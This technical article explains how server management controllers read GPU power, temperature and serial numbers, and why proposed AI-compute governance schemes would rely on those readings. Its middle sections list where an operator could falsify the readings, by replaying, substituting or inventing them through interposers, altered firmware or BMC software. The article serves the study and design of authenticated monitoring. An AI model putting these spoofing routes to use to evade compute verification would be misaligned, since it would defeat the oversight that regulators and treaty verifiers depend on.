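# Spoofing of GPU telemetry read by off-chip governance controllers

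## How a management controller reads a GPU, and why governance proposals would use it

GPU telemetry spoofing means presenting false readings from a graphics processing unit (GPU), such as a false power draw, temperature or serial number, to someone who relies on them. AI companies train and run their models on GPUs, often tens of thousands at a time. Each GPU reports its own condition so that the server can cool it and technicians can find faults, and normally nobody has a reason to falsify these readings. That could change under some proposals for regulating AI or verifying an international agreement about it, which would use the same readings, collected by a small controller inside the server, to check what GPUs are doing. The operator (the party that owns or runs the GPUs) may then have something to hide from the verifier (the regulator, treaty body or other party that relies on the controller's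 reports), and the operator owns the hardware between the GPU and the controller.

The usual candidate for that controller is the baseboard management controller (BMC), a second, much smaller computer that most servers already contain. It has its own processor and network connection, and it keeps working when the main processor is off or has crashed. Cloudflare's *How we used OpenBMC to support AI inference on GPUs* (2023) lists remote power management, sensors and the serial console among the BMC's functions. The article also shows a BMC using a GPU's temperature to control cooling. When Cloudflare added GPUs to existing servers, it could not keep the GPUs below 95°C under full load. An extra fan brought them down to 65°C, and the engineers then tuned the BMC so that fan speed followed the GPU's temperature.

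A GPU exchanges its working data with the rest of the server over PCI Express (PCIe), at tens of gigabytes per second. The BMC usually reaches the GPU over a sideband link, a separate and far slower connection used for management. The classic sideband link is I2C, which uses two wires, one for a clock signal and one for data, and can connect many chips, each with a short numeric address. SMBus is closely related to I2C but has slightly different electrical and clock-speed requirements. Both commonly run at 100 to 400 kilobits per second, and a newer bus, I3C, is faster. These speeds are enough to read a temperature every second but far too slow to inspect the contents of a training run.

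### From register reads to messages

Cloudflare's 2023 set-up is the simple kind. Using the server maker's schematics, its engineers traced an SMBus line from the BMC to a multiplexer, a switch that connects one bus to any of several others, and from there to the GPU's PCIe slot. Over that line they read a temperature sensor and a small memory chip (an EEPROM) that holds inventory data such as the manufacturer, product name and serial number. To read such a device, the BMC sends the device's address and the number of a register or memory location, and the device returns the bytes stored there. Software on the BMC compared the product name in the memory chip with a configuration file and, if they matched, published the sensor under the name in that file. The output showed a GPU temperature of 39°C.

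Newer systems instead send messages using the Management Component Transport Protocol (MCTP), which gives each component an endpoint number. The BMC addresses its requests to that number, and bridges forward the messages from one bus to the next. The same message can travel over SMBus, I3C, USB or PCIe, so the software can stay the same when the wiring changes. According to AMD's *Alveo Card Out-of-Band Management Specification for Server BMC*, the management firmware on a range of its accelerator cards accepts both a plain I2C protocol and MCTP messages over the same SMBus/I2C connection.

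The change to MCTP makes the reading easier to trust in some ways and harder in others. A plain sensor chip returns what it measured without involving GPU firmware, but the BMC cannot tell one such chip from another at the same address. With MCTP, a program on the GPU or its board composes the answer, which puts more software between the sensor and the reading. But the channel can also carry SPDM, a protocol by which a component proves its identity and firmware state.

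The Open Compute Project (OCP), through which data-center companies and their suppliers share hardware designs, has a specification for how management controllers communicate with GPUs. Blocker, Bodner and colleagues wrote version 0.5, an early draft titled *OCP GPU & Accelerator Management Interfaces*, for NVIDIA, Microsoft and Google because every new GPU design had needed its own management software. *Redfish Aggregation Guidance for Compute Expansion Modules* (2025), from DMTF, the industry association that maintains MCTP, cites version 0.9, and OpenBMC's *nvidia-gpu*, a code change from April 2025, builds on version 1, so individual requirements may have changed since the draft. *OCP Summit 2025 Compute Module Aggregation* (Raineri and Ramachandran, 2025) announced a new OCP workstream to standardize the management of whole systems that contain GPUs.

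For a GPU on an ordinary plug-in card, the draft specifies a sequence of steps. The BMC first reads the card's memory chip, which must hold valid manufacturer, product, part-number and serial-number fields. It then finds the card's MCTP endpoints and assigns their numbers, so an endpoint number shows where a component sits in the BMC's routing scheme, not what the component is. Next, the BMC checks identity and firmware through SPDM, discovers which sensors and controls the card offers, and starts regular monitoring. Blocker and colleagues require sensors for temperature, power, voltage regulators and health wherever the hardware has them, and the BMC must be able to read sensors such as power and temperature reliably once a second. The BMC can also limit the GPU, because the card must accept a power cap and its management controller must accept a reset command.

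Many AI servers instead carry their GPUs on a shared baseboard. DMTF's draft *GPU Profile Use Cases* expects the baseboard to have its own management controller, which it calls an accelerator management controller. This controller gives the server's BMC most of its data through Redfish, a standard web interface for managing servers. It also sends power and thermal readings over I2C or I3C, because the server needs those quickly.

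### One power reading, from sensor to web page

OpenBMC is open-source firmware for BMCs, and its change log, OpenBMC (2025), contains a convenient specimen. On 8 May 2025 an NVIDIA engineer added GPU power readings and recorded a test on a machine with GB200 GPUs. The Redfish entry for the first GPU gave its power as 27.181 W. (The GPU was presumably idle, since a chip of this class draws on the order of a thousand watts under load.)

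GPU boards typically sense current and voltage at the regulators or supply rails that feed the chip, and firmware on the GPU converts the measurements into a power figure. The GPU sends this figure only when the BMC requests it. In OpenBMC's power-sensor code, the BMC builds a message containing the command for current power draw, a sensor number and an averaging interval, and sends it to the GPU's MCTP endpoint. The driver does not specify the physical link, and the test record does not show which one the GB200 machine used. On a server like Cloudflare's, the message would travel over SMBus and through a multiplexer.

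The GPU's firmware sends back a completion code and a whole number of milliwatts, in this case 27,181. In the April 2025 version of the code, the BMC waits two seconds for this reply. Before accepting it, the BMC's software checks that it has the right message type, comes from the expected endpoint number and has the same instance number as the request. These checks stop the software from confusing one reply with another, but none of them uses a key or a signature.

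The driver then divides by 1,000 and publishes 27.181 on D-Bus, the message bus that programs on the BMC use to exchange data. A web server on the BMC reads the value from D-Bus and presents it as a Redfish entry. A governance agent could read the value from D-Bus as a program running on the BMC, or query Redfish over the network as a remote system.

The finished entry contains the reading, its unit, a minimum and maximum, and a status of "OK" and "Enabled", but no timestamp or signature. The maximum is 4,294,967.295 W, the largest number of milliwatts that fits in 32 bits, which is too high to help identify implausible readings. (Another version of the driver sets it at 5,000 W.) When a request fails, the power driver logs an error and leaves the published value unchanged, so an agent that reads only the number can't tell a fresh reading from an old one.

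On a shared baseboard, the path is longer. The baseboard's controller collects the values and models them in its own Redfish service, and the server's BMC copies those entries into its own service. DMTF expects the BMC to make some changes so that a customer can manage the machine as one unit. The BMC merges two descriptions of the system into one, and it may rename entries to avoid clashes and write its own metric definitions instead of using the baseboard's. The entry an agent reads can therefore be a copy of a copy, under a different name from the original.

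### What the BMC can read, and how often

In OpenBMC's device code, the same driver runs a loop that requests the GPU's temperature, its margin below the throttling point, its memory temperature, power, peak power, energy and voltage, then waits for a configured interval and repeats. The BMC requests the serial and part numbers separately, when it sets the GPU up, and retries up to three times if the GPU does not respond.

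| Reading | Where it originates | When the BMC gets a new value |
|---|---|---|
| Power, energy, voltage | Electrical sensing on the GPU or its board, converted by GPU firmware | Every polling cycle; the OCP draft requires support for one-second reads of power |
| Temperature | Sensors in the GPU and its memory, or a separate chip on the card | Every polling cycle; one-second reads in the OCP draft |
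| Utilization | Activity counters inside the GPU | No command in OpenBMC's driver; the OCP draft foresees counters every few "seconds" |
| Identity | Serial and part numbers that GPU firmware reports, or a memory chip on the card | At set-up or on demand |

A BMC may not be able to read utilization directly, although of the four kinds of reading it comes closest to showing a verifier how hard the GPU is working and at what. The command list in OpenBMC covers temperature, power, energy, voltage, inventory and the state of the PCIe link, but not how busy the processor is. In fuller configurations, the BMC also collects activity counters such as memory bandwidth and the traffic between GPUs. Where those are missing, an agent on the BMC would have to infer activity from power and temperature.

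The BMC can request a GPU's serial number, device identifier, firmware version, build date, and rack and slot location. In the test log, one GB200 reported a 13-digit serial number and an NVIDIA part number. The GPU's firmware returns these as text strings. A verifier could compare them with a sales record, but the strings alone don't prove that the GPU answering is the one they belong to.

Most people monitor GPUs through NVML rather than the sideband link. NVML is NVIDIA's library for reading GPU telemetry from the host computer, and the nvidia-smi command also uses it. An NVML request goes from a program on the host to NVIDIA's driver in the operating system, then over PCIe to the GPU. NVML's standard readings include utilization, which is the share of a recent sampling window (a sixth of a second to a second, depending on the product) in which at least one program was running on the GPU.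 A GPU that does trivial work the whole time therefore has a utilization of 100%.

NVML needs a running operating system and a working driver, and whoever administers the host controls both. A sideband reading bypasses the host. Blocker and colleagues want a card to be ready for management traffic within 60 seconds of power-on, and they note that discovery typically finishes before the host's operating system has booted. A compromised or doctored operating system therefore can't simply intercept the BMC's request to the GPU, which makes the sideband link more attractive to a verifier. But both routes rely on the GPU's own sensors and firmware, so an error there can affect both readings.

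### Why governance designers consider this position

An off-die governance controller sits outside the GPU chip and checks or enforces rules on the GPU's use. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) contains the most developed discussion of putting one in the BMC's place. It proposes a system called FlexHEG, with two main parts: an auditable "Guarantee Processor" that monitors an accelerator's use and checks it against agreed rules, and a "Secure Enclosure" that protects the equipment from physical tampering. An AI developer could use FlexHEG to show, for example, that a cluster had kept to an agreed limit on computation, without handing over code or models.

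Speed is a major reason to use existing parts. Petrie and Aarne want such a system ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, before the biggest data-center build-outs are complete. Building it into the GPU itself would give better security and better access to data, but they estimate that the new chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of the manufacturer's work to displace the old ones in frontier AI development. Even if work had started when they published in April 2025, that would have taken until roughly the beginning of 2029 on the fastest estimate. Swapping a component in existing servers avoids most of that wait. It also covers GPUs already sold, including those in countries that can't buy the latest generation.

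They suggest several components that could do the job, including the network card and the BMC. They are most interested in BMCs built to the Datacenter Secure Control Module (DC-SCM) standard, which puts a server's management and security functions on a replaceable module instead of soldering them to the motherboard. Data-center operators already have a reason to want this, since they can replace the module for a security update and keep the motherboard. NVIDIA's NVL72, a rack-scale system with 72 GPUs, is mostly compatible with the standard. Its module is slightly smaller but has the same electrical interfaces.

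The DC-SCM has practical advantages for governance. It matters less to the GPU's performance than a network card does, so a modified one is less likely to slow anything down, and a dedicated FlexHEG version could replace it fairly easily. It already receives information about the board, including power use. Because it connects through PCIe, it might also be possible to give it read access to the GPU's memory, which would reveal far more about a workload than power and temperature do. The controls in the OCP draft, which let a controller cap a GPU's power or reset it, also allow crude enforcement without any change to the chip.

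One drawback is that an ordinary BMC has a modest processor, whereas Petrie and Aarne would like a Guarantee Processor that could redo the work of one of the 192 processing units on an NVIDIA Blackwell GPU as a spot check. No BMC in common use is nearly that powerful, so a drop-in replacement would need a much more powerful chip or have to use simpler checks. They accept that reusing existing components may mean compromising on some of their requirements.

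Their other reservation is that DC-SCM modules are not on the main data path, so data readings "may be easier for an ...". They don't explain why, but the likely reason is that a training run needs nothing from the management link. If a false temperature or power figure goes to the BMC, the GPUs go on computing as before, provided that cooling and power protection still work. A network card, by contrast, handles data that the computation needs, so an operator who tampers with that data risks spoiling the work. Their preferred design uses this by putting the Guarantee Processor on that path. Memory access might not solve the problem either, because Petrie and Aarne note that a sophisticated actor may be able to spoof reads over PCIe when these pass through several components.

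Elsewhere they describe power consumption as a data source that is "difficult to falsify without physical modifications". This is consistent with the earlier point if it refers to the electricity a GPU draws rather than to a report of it. A GPU under heavy load draws a lot of power, and hiding that from an instrument on the supply cable takes physical work, whereas the 27.181 W in the Redfish entry is a number that arrived in a message. For Petrie and Aarne, the trustworthiness of a measurement depends partly on whether it is taken inside the Secure Enclosure. An enclosure around a whole server tray could include the BMC, the GPUs and the wiring between them, while a replacement module on its own secures only itself.

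The operator owns and houses everything else on the path, including the GPU board with its sensors, the multiplexer, the baseboard controller and the network over which Redfish data leaves the machine. NVIDIA signs the firmware on its GPUs, which limits how an operator can change it, but an unmodified baseboard controller runs whatever firmware the operator installs, and large operators already write their own. Cloudflare chose OpenBMC so that it could change its servers without waiting for their manufacturer, and its staff decided which sensor would appear under which name. In the April 2025 test on the GB200 machine, OpenBMC's listing marked the published temperature value as writable.

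None of this is a flaw for these systems' intended purpose. An operator who falsifies a temperature reading in an ordinary data center risks overheating their own GPU, so the standards don't need to protect the BMC's readings from its owner. Cloudflare's engineers could check their new temperature readings against the GPU vendor's software, and the inventory data against the asset sheet that came with the hardware. A verifier who tried the same would be running that software on the operator's computer, and would probably have to ask the operator for the asset sheet.

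## Where false readings could enter

Someone could change a reading at six places on its way from the GPU's sensors to a verifier: the sensing circuit, the GPU's firmware, the sideband link, intermediate chips on the board, the BMC's firmware and the governance agent. An operator needs to tamper with only one of them to deceive the verifier. The work required varies widely between them, and so does how much it grows from one server to thousands.

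### Four classes of falsification

An invented value is a number that no sensor produced, such as a reading of 150 W for a GPU drawing 700 W. A true reading that has been scaled down also counts. Replay presents genuine readings from an earlier time, such as reporting last week's idle hours in place of this week's training run. Substitution presents genuine, current readings from another device. It can make a busy GPU look idle, or make a GPU that has been removed from the building appear to still be there if another GPU reports its serial number. Suppression removes readings or hides a whole GPU from the controller's inventory.

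The classes can be hard to tell apart. OpenBMC's power driver keeps the old value when a request fails, so suppression looks like a replay of the last good reading instead of leaving the expected visible gap.

| Entry point | Readings at risk | Physical access | From one server to thousands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing circuit | Power and voltage, sometimes temperature | Needed on every board | Poor, unless the board's manufacturer takes part |
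| GPU firmware | All | Not needed, but the GPU must accept the firmware | Very good once such firmware exists |
| Sideband link | Everything that crosses it | Usually needed | Requires extra hardware in each server |
| Identity memory on the board | Serial and part numbers | Depends on write protection | Good where software can write to it |
| Intermediate chips | Everything from the GPUs behind them | Not needed where the operator can change their firmware | Good |
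| BMC firmware | All | Not needed | Very good, through ordinary fleet updates |
| Governance agent | All | Not needed if the operator administers its computer | Very good |

All four classes are possible at most of these points. The main exceptions are the sensing circuit, where an alteration mostly produces wrong values, and the identity memory, where an attacker would probably aim for substitution.

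Operators always have physical access to their own servers, so the third column reflects how much labor each change takes and what traces it leaves. Altering ten thousand boards takes many technicians, any of whom might talk, and an inspector could find any of the altered boards. A software change takes a few engineers, and the operator can reverse it before an inspection.

### The sensing circuit and GPU firmware

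If someone alters the circuit that measures current or voltage, unmodified GPU firmware will convert the wrong measurement into a wrong power figure. Every later stage passes on the error, and a signature added by the firmware would cover the false figure. *SentryBus* (More, Batista and colleagues, 2026), a study of tampering between sensors and processors, cites experiments that fooled sensors in other machines from outside the electronics, including some that manipulated the sensing in a medical infusion pump and others that used sound to disturb gyroscopes and accelerometers.

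Altering the power-measurement circuit does not change the serial number or the activity counters. It can also be risky for the operator, because a GPU may use the same measurement to stay within its power limit, and a low reading could let the chip draw more power than its board can safely supply.

An operator could falsify more by modifying the GPU firmware, which composes every reading that the BMC receives by message. Modified firmware could report anything, and one version would work on every GPU of the same model. To run it, the operator would have to get around the manufacturer's signature through a flaw, a leaked key or the manufacturer's cooperation. Saleh K. (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, looks for measurements that don't rely on trusted firmware or the vendor's counters, on the grounds that resourceful adversaries can modify or virtualize current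 GPUs.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of governance mechanisms and their feasibility, rates the counters already in GPUs as the cheapest basis for measuring computation on the chip but the weakest against an adversary, because they were designed for debugging and are accessible through firmware interfaces. Both works base their judgments on the design, without showing an operator changing the readings of a current data-center GPU through its firmware.

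### Why a plain bus message proves nothing about its sender

In a plain I2C or SMBus read, whichever device responds to the address supplies the data. The response contains no key, signature, counter or timestamp. The only address in the exchange is the one the BMC sent, so the BMC can confirm only that a device responded there.

Revision 1.1 of the SMBus standard introduced an optional error check, according to *SMBus FAQ Contents*. The sender treats the message as a long binary number, divides it by a fixed constant using arithmetic without carries, and appends the one-byte remainder. The receiver repeats the division and compares the result. Microchip's *Packet Error Checking (PEC)* says that the check covers the addresses and read/write bits, among other things, and that its purpose is reliability.

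The check byte detects accidental errors well. If electrical noise scrambles a message completely, the result has only about a 1 in 256 chance of matching its check byte. But the formula is public and uses no secret, so anyone who composes a false message can calculate the right byte for it. A replayed message also passes, because its original check byte is still correct. To detect forgery, the calculation would have to include a key that the forger lacks, and to detect replay it would also have to include something new each time, such as a random number chosen by the receiver.

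Each MCTP message has a source field, but the sender fills it in. In *Lights Out*, a talk for the Black Hat conference in August 2026, the security researcher HD Moore described membership of the bus as the only credential that the MCTP path checks. His examples of a hostile member include a counterfeit part, a second-hand riser card and a network card with a firmware flaw. An attacker could exploit the last of these without physical access by taking over a card already in the server.

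DMTF's members have known about this weakness for years. In *Platform Security*, a presentation on SPDM, Ponnuru (2020) warned that attackers could tamper with unencrypted traffic between a server's components or insert hostile components among them. SPDM is the industry's remedy, but using it to check a GPU's identity doesn't automatically protect the readings. In the OCP draft, the BMC can repeat the identity check at any time, but the sensor readings travel in separate messages.

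### What an interposer can do

The best measurements of tampering on such a link come from More and colleagues, who worked with a small optical pulse sensor instead of a GPU. They distinguish several positions an attacker could take. A device attached alongside a genuine sensor can add traffic or cause collisions, but it can't reliably replace the sensor's response, because both devices drive the same wires. An interposer, which sits in the connection, can modify, delay, replay or withhold responses. A replacement sensor at the same address can leave no evidence in the digital traffic if it imitates the original closely enough.

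In tests, an interposer that passed readings through unaltered raised the median read time from 935 to 943 microseconds, an increase of 0.842%. The receiving computer still got a reading every 20 milliseconds, and the average values matched. The timing became less regular, with the standard deviation rising from 0.05 to about 2 microseconds. A monitor with precise timing might notice the difference, but a BMC that polls every second or so and waits up to two seconds for a reply almost certainly would not.

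The experiment shows that an interposer can be nearly invisible to the receiver. It doesn't show how often a monitor would catch one that falsifies readings, because More and colleagues had yet to run their attack trials and give no detection rate. A GPU link would also be harder to imitate than their sensor, with more kinds of message and sometimes a faster bus. Against that, they cite TPM Genie, a 2018 interposer that changed traffic between a computer and its security chip, a more complicated conversation than a sensor reading. (The Trusted Computing Group, which sets the standard for those chips, has issued guidance on protecting that bus.)

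For thousands of servers, the operator would need an interposer on each link, or a supplier willing to build one into a board or cable.

### Identity data in ordinary memory

Serial numbers are easier to spoof than sensor readings because they stay the same. On a plug-in card, the BMC first reads them from a small memory chip. DMTF's *Field Replaceable Unit (FRU) Data Specification* (2025) defines a format for this data and allows either an ordinary memory chip or a device that emulates one. If the BMC fetches the data by message instead, the component may generate it on request. The format has no field for a signature, and its only protection is an optional checksum, which is longer than the SMBus check byte but also uses no secret key.

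Xilinx's *FRU Board Info* gives the layout of the board data in an accelerator card's memory. The serial number is 14 characters of plain text, and a one-byte checksum covers that area of the memory. A copy of another card's data would therefore pass every check the format provides.

A falsified serial number in this memory would have to match the one that GPU firmware can also report, and a verifier who saw two GPUs with the same number would be suspicious. A number copied from a GPU the verifier doesn't see, perhaps a broken or smuggled one, would avoid that duplication. This memory can establish at most which device the operator says is in the slot.

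### Chips between the GPU and the BMC

A multiplexer is a simple chip that determines which device the BMC reads. If it connects the wrong branch of the bus, the BMC receives genuine values from a different GPU instead of the intended one.

Many boards also have a chip that runs its own firmware and reports the GPU's telemetry. AMD's Alveo cards have a satellite controller for this. *PLDM Telemetry*, from Xilinx, which AMD acquired, explains that the controller stores the latest sensor values and sends them to the BMC on request, so the BMC reads a copy even when nothing has been tampered with. Other Xilinx documentation says the same controller supplies the host computer's readings through another chip. Altered firmware on the controller could therefore falsify both sets of readings at once, and a verifier who compared them would find that they matched.

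On a shared baseboard, the management controller handles a group of GPUs, typically eight, so one change to its firmware affects them all. An operator that doesn't write this firmware would need help from the manufacturer or a flaw in the update process to change it.

### The BMC's firmware and the agent

The BMC is the easiest place to falsify readings at scale. Its software receives values from every GPU in the server and can change them after the transfer has finished. More and colleagues note that changing a value in the receiving computer's memory leaves no evidence on the bus. Operators already have tools for installing BMC firmware on thousands of machines overnight, and an operator that runs its own version of OpenBMC does not need to break into anything.

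Published security flaws matter more where the verifier has tried to take that control away, for instance by requiring BMC firmware that only the verifier can sign. This would work only if the BMC refused all other firmware, and the record on this is poor. The security company Binarly (2026) describes a long series of fixes to how Supermicro's BMCs validate firmware. Its researchers bypassed one fix in September 2025 and then the next ones, and Supermicro released further patches in January 2026.

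BMC firmware from vendors other than Supermicro also appears to be vulnerable. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's security team found 18 vulnerabilities in BMC firmware and wrote nine working exploits. SecurityWeek reported that the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned in June 2025 that attackers were already exploiting a flaw in BMC firmware from AMI, a major supplier.

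Moore then presented 123 confirmed findings in 2026, nine of them critical. Exploiting most of the findings requires a valid login, which an operator would have. In a sample of 130,448 management devices on internal company networks, almost all of them BMCs, the share an attacker could take over without a login rose from 8.3% to 29.2% once the new findings were included. *Lights Out BMC Research*, a notice from Moore's company, runZero, lists OpenBMC and the controllers of Supermicro, HPE and Dell among the affected products.

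These figures cover all kinds of servers, many of them old, and a carefully maintained AI cluster may do much better. But ordinary defenses won't help a verifier much. InfoQ's *BMC Vulnerabilities Put Thousands of Servers at Risk of Hardware-Level Compromise* recommends separate management networks and tightly restricted access, which keep outsiders away from the BMC but leave the operator in control of it.

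Moore recounts that iLOBleed, malware that researchers found in HPE management controllers in 2021, faked firmware upgrades and remained in place. An administrator who checked a controller's firmware version would have seen false information. This counts as an invented value in this section's terms, though it concerned the controller's state and not a GPU's.

The last place a false reading could enter is the governance agent. If the agent runs on the operator's BMC, whoever administers the BMC can change the values it reads, stop it or replace it. An agent on a separate computer is safer from direct interference, but it still depends on what the BMC publishes. Encrypting the connection or signing the agent's report would protect the reading only from that point onward. Agents on the host that read NVML have the same weakness, and *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI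 Governance* (2026) describes it as the main vulnerability of on-chip counters, because software under the operator's control reads them.

### Making the numbers agree

A falsifier can't choose each number freely, because power, temperature, voltage and clock speed depend on one another. The power a chip uses for switching is roughly

P = a × C × V² × f

where a is the share of its circuits that switch in each cycle, C is their electrical capacitance, V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. A GPU can run at a high clock speed and use little power if it has little to do. But high power at a very low clock speed is implausible, and so is near-idle power from a GPU that reports heavy work at full speed.

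A GPU's temperature lags behind its power draw. In the simplest model, the GPU settles at the temperature of its cooling air plus R × P, where R is its thermal resistance and P is its power, and it covers 63% of the distance to that level in one time constant. Suppose R is 0.06°C per watt and the time constant is 20 seconds (illustrative figures, since real GPUs have several time constants). A jump from 100 to 700 W would eventually raise the temperature by 36°C, but by less than 2°C in the first second and about 23°C after 20 seconds. A BMC that polls once a second could flag a reported temperature that jumped together with the power or never moved.

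Some of the readings that OpenBMC's driver collects are even more closely related. The increase in the energy counter should equal power added up over time, so someone who falsified only the power reading would soon contradict the counter. Temperature plus the remaining margin should equal the GPU's throttling point, and peak power shouldn't be lower than the present power reading.

These consistency checks catch carelessly invented readings, but someone with a good thermal model can generate false readings that agree with each other. Replayed or substituted readings also agree, because a real GPU produced the whole set, but they may not match events outside it. For example, a recording from last week won't respond when the controller lowers the GPU's power cap or the room warms up. How much such comparisons would catch, especially with a power meter outside the server, is a separate question.

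Falsifying temperature readings can also disrupt cooling. The OCP draft groups temperature sensors into cooling domains so that the management controller can use them to control fans or power. If a false low temperature reaches that control loop, the fans slow down while the GPU is working hard. The chip gets hotter until its own protection slows it or shuts it down, and the operator loses some of the computation that the deception was meant to hide. Running the fans fast all the time would avoid this, but it would use more electricity and give the operator another reading to explain.

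The need to keep cooling working mainly constrains falsification before readings reach the BMC. Software on the BMC could send true temperatures to the fan control and false ones to the governance agent, and the cooling would work normally. The BMC, the easiest place to falsify readings at scale, is therefore also where physical constraints limit falsification least.

### What anyone has demonstrated

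No published research appears to show falsified GPU sideband readings deceiving a governance agent. Such agents are still mostly proposals, so there has been little to attack. In the closest work on GPUs, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tried 20 families of strategies for disguising training as other work, but their classifier received genuine readings through NVML. For cases where the operator owns the hardware, they assume that a protective mechanism stops anyone from altering the counters or feeding synthetic telemetry to the monitor. Their detection rates therefore don't show how well the classifier would work if that assumption failed.

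The case that sideband falsification would work is an inference from similar systems. It draws on the interposer work on sensors and security chips and on older research on power-management buses. In *PMFault*, Chen and Oswald (2023) exploited a voltage regulator that accepted any message that reached it. They used flaws in a Supermicro server's BMC to send commands over an I2C-based bus to this regulator, which powers the main processor. They needed control of the host's operating system but not physical access or a BMC login. Lowering the voltage caused errors inside a protected area of an Intel processor, and raising it to 2.84 V, against a rated maximum of 1.52 V, permanently destroyed a processor.

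That attack concerned a CPU and sent false commands to a regulator, whereas telemetry spoofing sends false readings to a controller. It also depended on one generation of boards. Supermicro's next generation checked BMC firmware at startup and filtered commands on the bus, and either measure was enough to stop the attack. The lack of authentication does carry over to GPUs, since a BMC on a plain I2C link can detect a false reading no better than that regulator could detect a false command.

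An operator who writes the software that publishes readings from the BMC or the agent can make it publish false ones, which is clear without an experiment. Most of the uncertainty is about how much it would cost to falsify readings at the link or in the GPU's firmware on thousands of current machines, and how many months the deception would last.

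## The case for authenticating the sideband link

A BMC on an unauthenticated management link accepts any message from the right address. The most direct remedy is to give each GPU a secret key and use it to protect every reading before it leaves the chip. The argument for this is that GPUs already report enough for a verifier to tell what kind of work they are doing, and only proof that the reports arrive unaltered is missing. Most of the required technology also exists already. SPDM, which the OCP draft uses to check a GPU's identity, can also protect the messages that follow, so nobody would have to add sensors or put a new chip on the data path.

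### What unaltered readings would show

The best evidence that the readings are informative comes from Rahman and Tajdari. They recorded nine NVML counters once a second: power, temperature, GPU utilization, memory utilization, memory in use, two clock speeds, and PCIe traffic in each direction. Their 1,404 runs covered nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, and included ordinary training, disguised training, inference (running a finished model) and unrelated work such as rendering and cryptocurrency mining. A classifier using 30 seconds of readings detected whether a GPU was training a model with 98.2% accuracy, and it did almost as well with 5 seconds. Its accuracy was at least 99.4% on each GPU model missing from its training data.

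About 3% of the windows without any training set off a false alarm. A site with thousands of GPUs would get many false alarms at that rate, so a verifier would have to judge each workload over many windows or raise the alarm threshold.

Deliberately disguised training was a harder test. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari devised ways to make training look like something else, then retrained the classifier on the results. To estimate how well it would detect a new trick, they left each of the 20 families of tricks out of the training data in turn and tested the classifier on that family. It detected training spread over several GPUs at least 99.6% of the time, but did much worse against some tricks designed with knowledge of an earlier classifier's inner workings. The average detection rate was 87% for fine-tuning a whole model while mixing in other work, and 43% for LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning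 that changes only a small set of parameters.

The 43% figure is less alarming than it looks, because LoRA fine-tuning on a single GPU is much smaller than the training runs most proposals would limit. However, the experiments used single servers with at most eight GPUs, and all the disguises were written in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning framework. An evader who writes custom GPU code might disguise a workload better.

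Detection should hold up because training on a given amount of text takes roughly three times the energy of just processing it. Both involve a forward pass, which produces the model's output, but training adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the model and takes about twice as much computation. An evader can spread that energy out by leaving the GPU idle between bursts, but a GPU that is idle 95% of the time does only a twentieth of the work. The classifier's average detection rate for this idle padding, at levels up to 95%, was still 98%.

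This constraint applies to someone who disguises the computation, but not to someone who changes the telemetry afterwards, because that uses no extra energy and doesn't slow training.

When nobody interferes, the readings seem to be accurate. Rahman and Tajdari compared NVML's power figure with a plug-in meter on one desktop machine. For ordinary workloads, each additional watt in the NVML figure corresponded to an additional 0.97 W at the wall.

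The 98.2% accuracy doesn't carry over directly to a BMC, because OpenBMC's driver reads only two of the nine counters, power and temperature, and Rahman and Tajdari don't report accuracy for those two alone. To get the same result over the sideband link, a verifier would need GPU makers to expose the other seven counters there too.

### Three conditions

Rahman and Tajdari's result depends on three protections they did not build. First, the monitor must read the counters through a path that the operator can't tamper with, such as a protected part of the GPU's firmware. Second, the readings must be authenticated with a key rooted in the hardware and tied to a fresh random number, so that nobody can swap in readings from a permitted workload or replay old ones. Third, the monitor must start only from approved software, including its classifier. Otherwise an operator could install a version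 that labels every workload as inference.

SPDM mainly addresses the second condition. It also helps with the other two, because a device can use it to report which firmware it is running.

### From a factory key to a protected reading

DMTF published version 1.4 of the core standard, *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025), in May 2025, and iTeh Standards' *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* shows the SPDM documents issued together as an international standard. The protocol has two roles, a requester that starts the conversation and a responder that replies. For telemetry, the controller would be the requester and the GPU the responder. Cremers, Dax and Naska, in *Formal Analysis of SPDM*, set out the protocol's phases, which for a GPU would run like this:

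1. At the factory, the manufacturer installs a private key in the GPU, along with a certificate for the matching public key. Only the private key can produce the GPU's signature, but anyone with the public key can check it.
2. The controller asks which SPDM versions, capabilities and algorithms the GPU supports, and the two settle on a common set.
3. The controller fetches the GPU's certificate chain, a series of signed statements that leads from the GPU's key back to a root key the controller already trusts. If it has the chain from an earlier session, it can compare a short digest instead.
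4. The controller sends a challenge that contains a fresh random number, or nonce. The GPU signs the nonce together with a transcript of the conversation. A recording of an earlier answer fails because it contains the wrong nonce.
5. The controller asks for measurements, which are typically hashes (digital fingerprints) of the GPU's firmware and settings, and includes another nonce. The GPU signs its reply, and the controller compares the hashes with approved values.
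6. The controller and the GPU agree on session keys that nobody else has.
7. The controller requests power, temperature and other readings inside the session, and the GPU uses the session keys to protect each reply.

Step 6 normally uses a Diffie–Hellman exchange. The controller generates a secret number *a* and sends g^a, and the GPU generates a secret number *b* and sends g^b, where g is a public element of a mathematical group chosen for this use. Both can then calculate g^(ab) and derive the session keys from it. An eavesdropper who sees only g^a and g^b has no practical way to calculate g^(ab).

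The key exchange alone would not stop an interposer from agreeing on one set of keys with the controller and another with the GPU. SPDM prevents this by having the GPU sign a transcript that includes both public values. The interposer would have to replace the GPU's value with its own, and it can't sign the altered transcript.

By default, only the GPU proves its identity. The GPU can also require the controller to prove its own, which is important when the controller sets a power cap but matters little when it only reads a temperature.

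DMTF's *Secured Messages using SPDM Specification* (2025) defines the envelope for step 7. It holds a session number, a sequence number, the content and a mandatory message authentication code, which is a check value calculated with the session key. Encryption is optional. A companion document, DMTF's *Secured Messages using SPDM over MCTP Binding Specification* (2025), allows the envelope to carry any other type of MCTP message, so the power request that OpenBMC sends today could go in unchanged.

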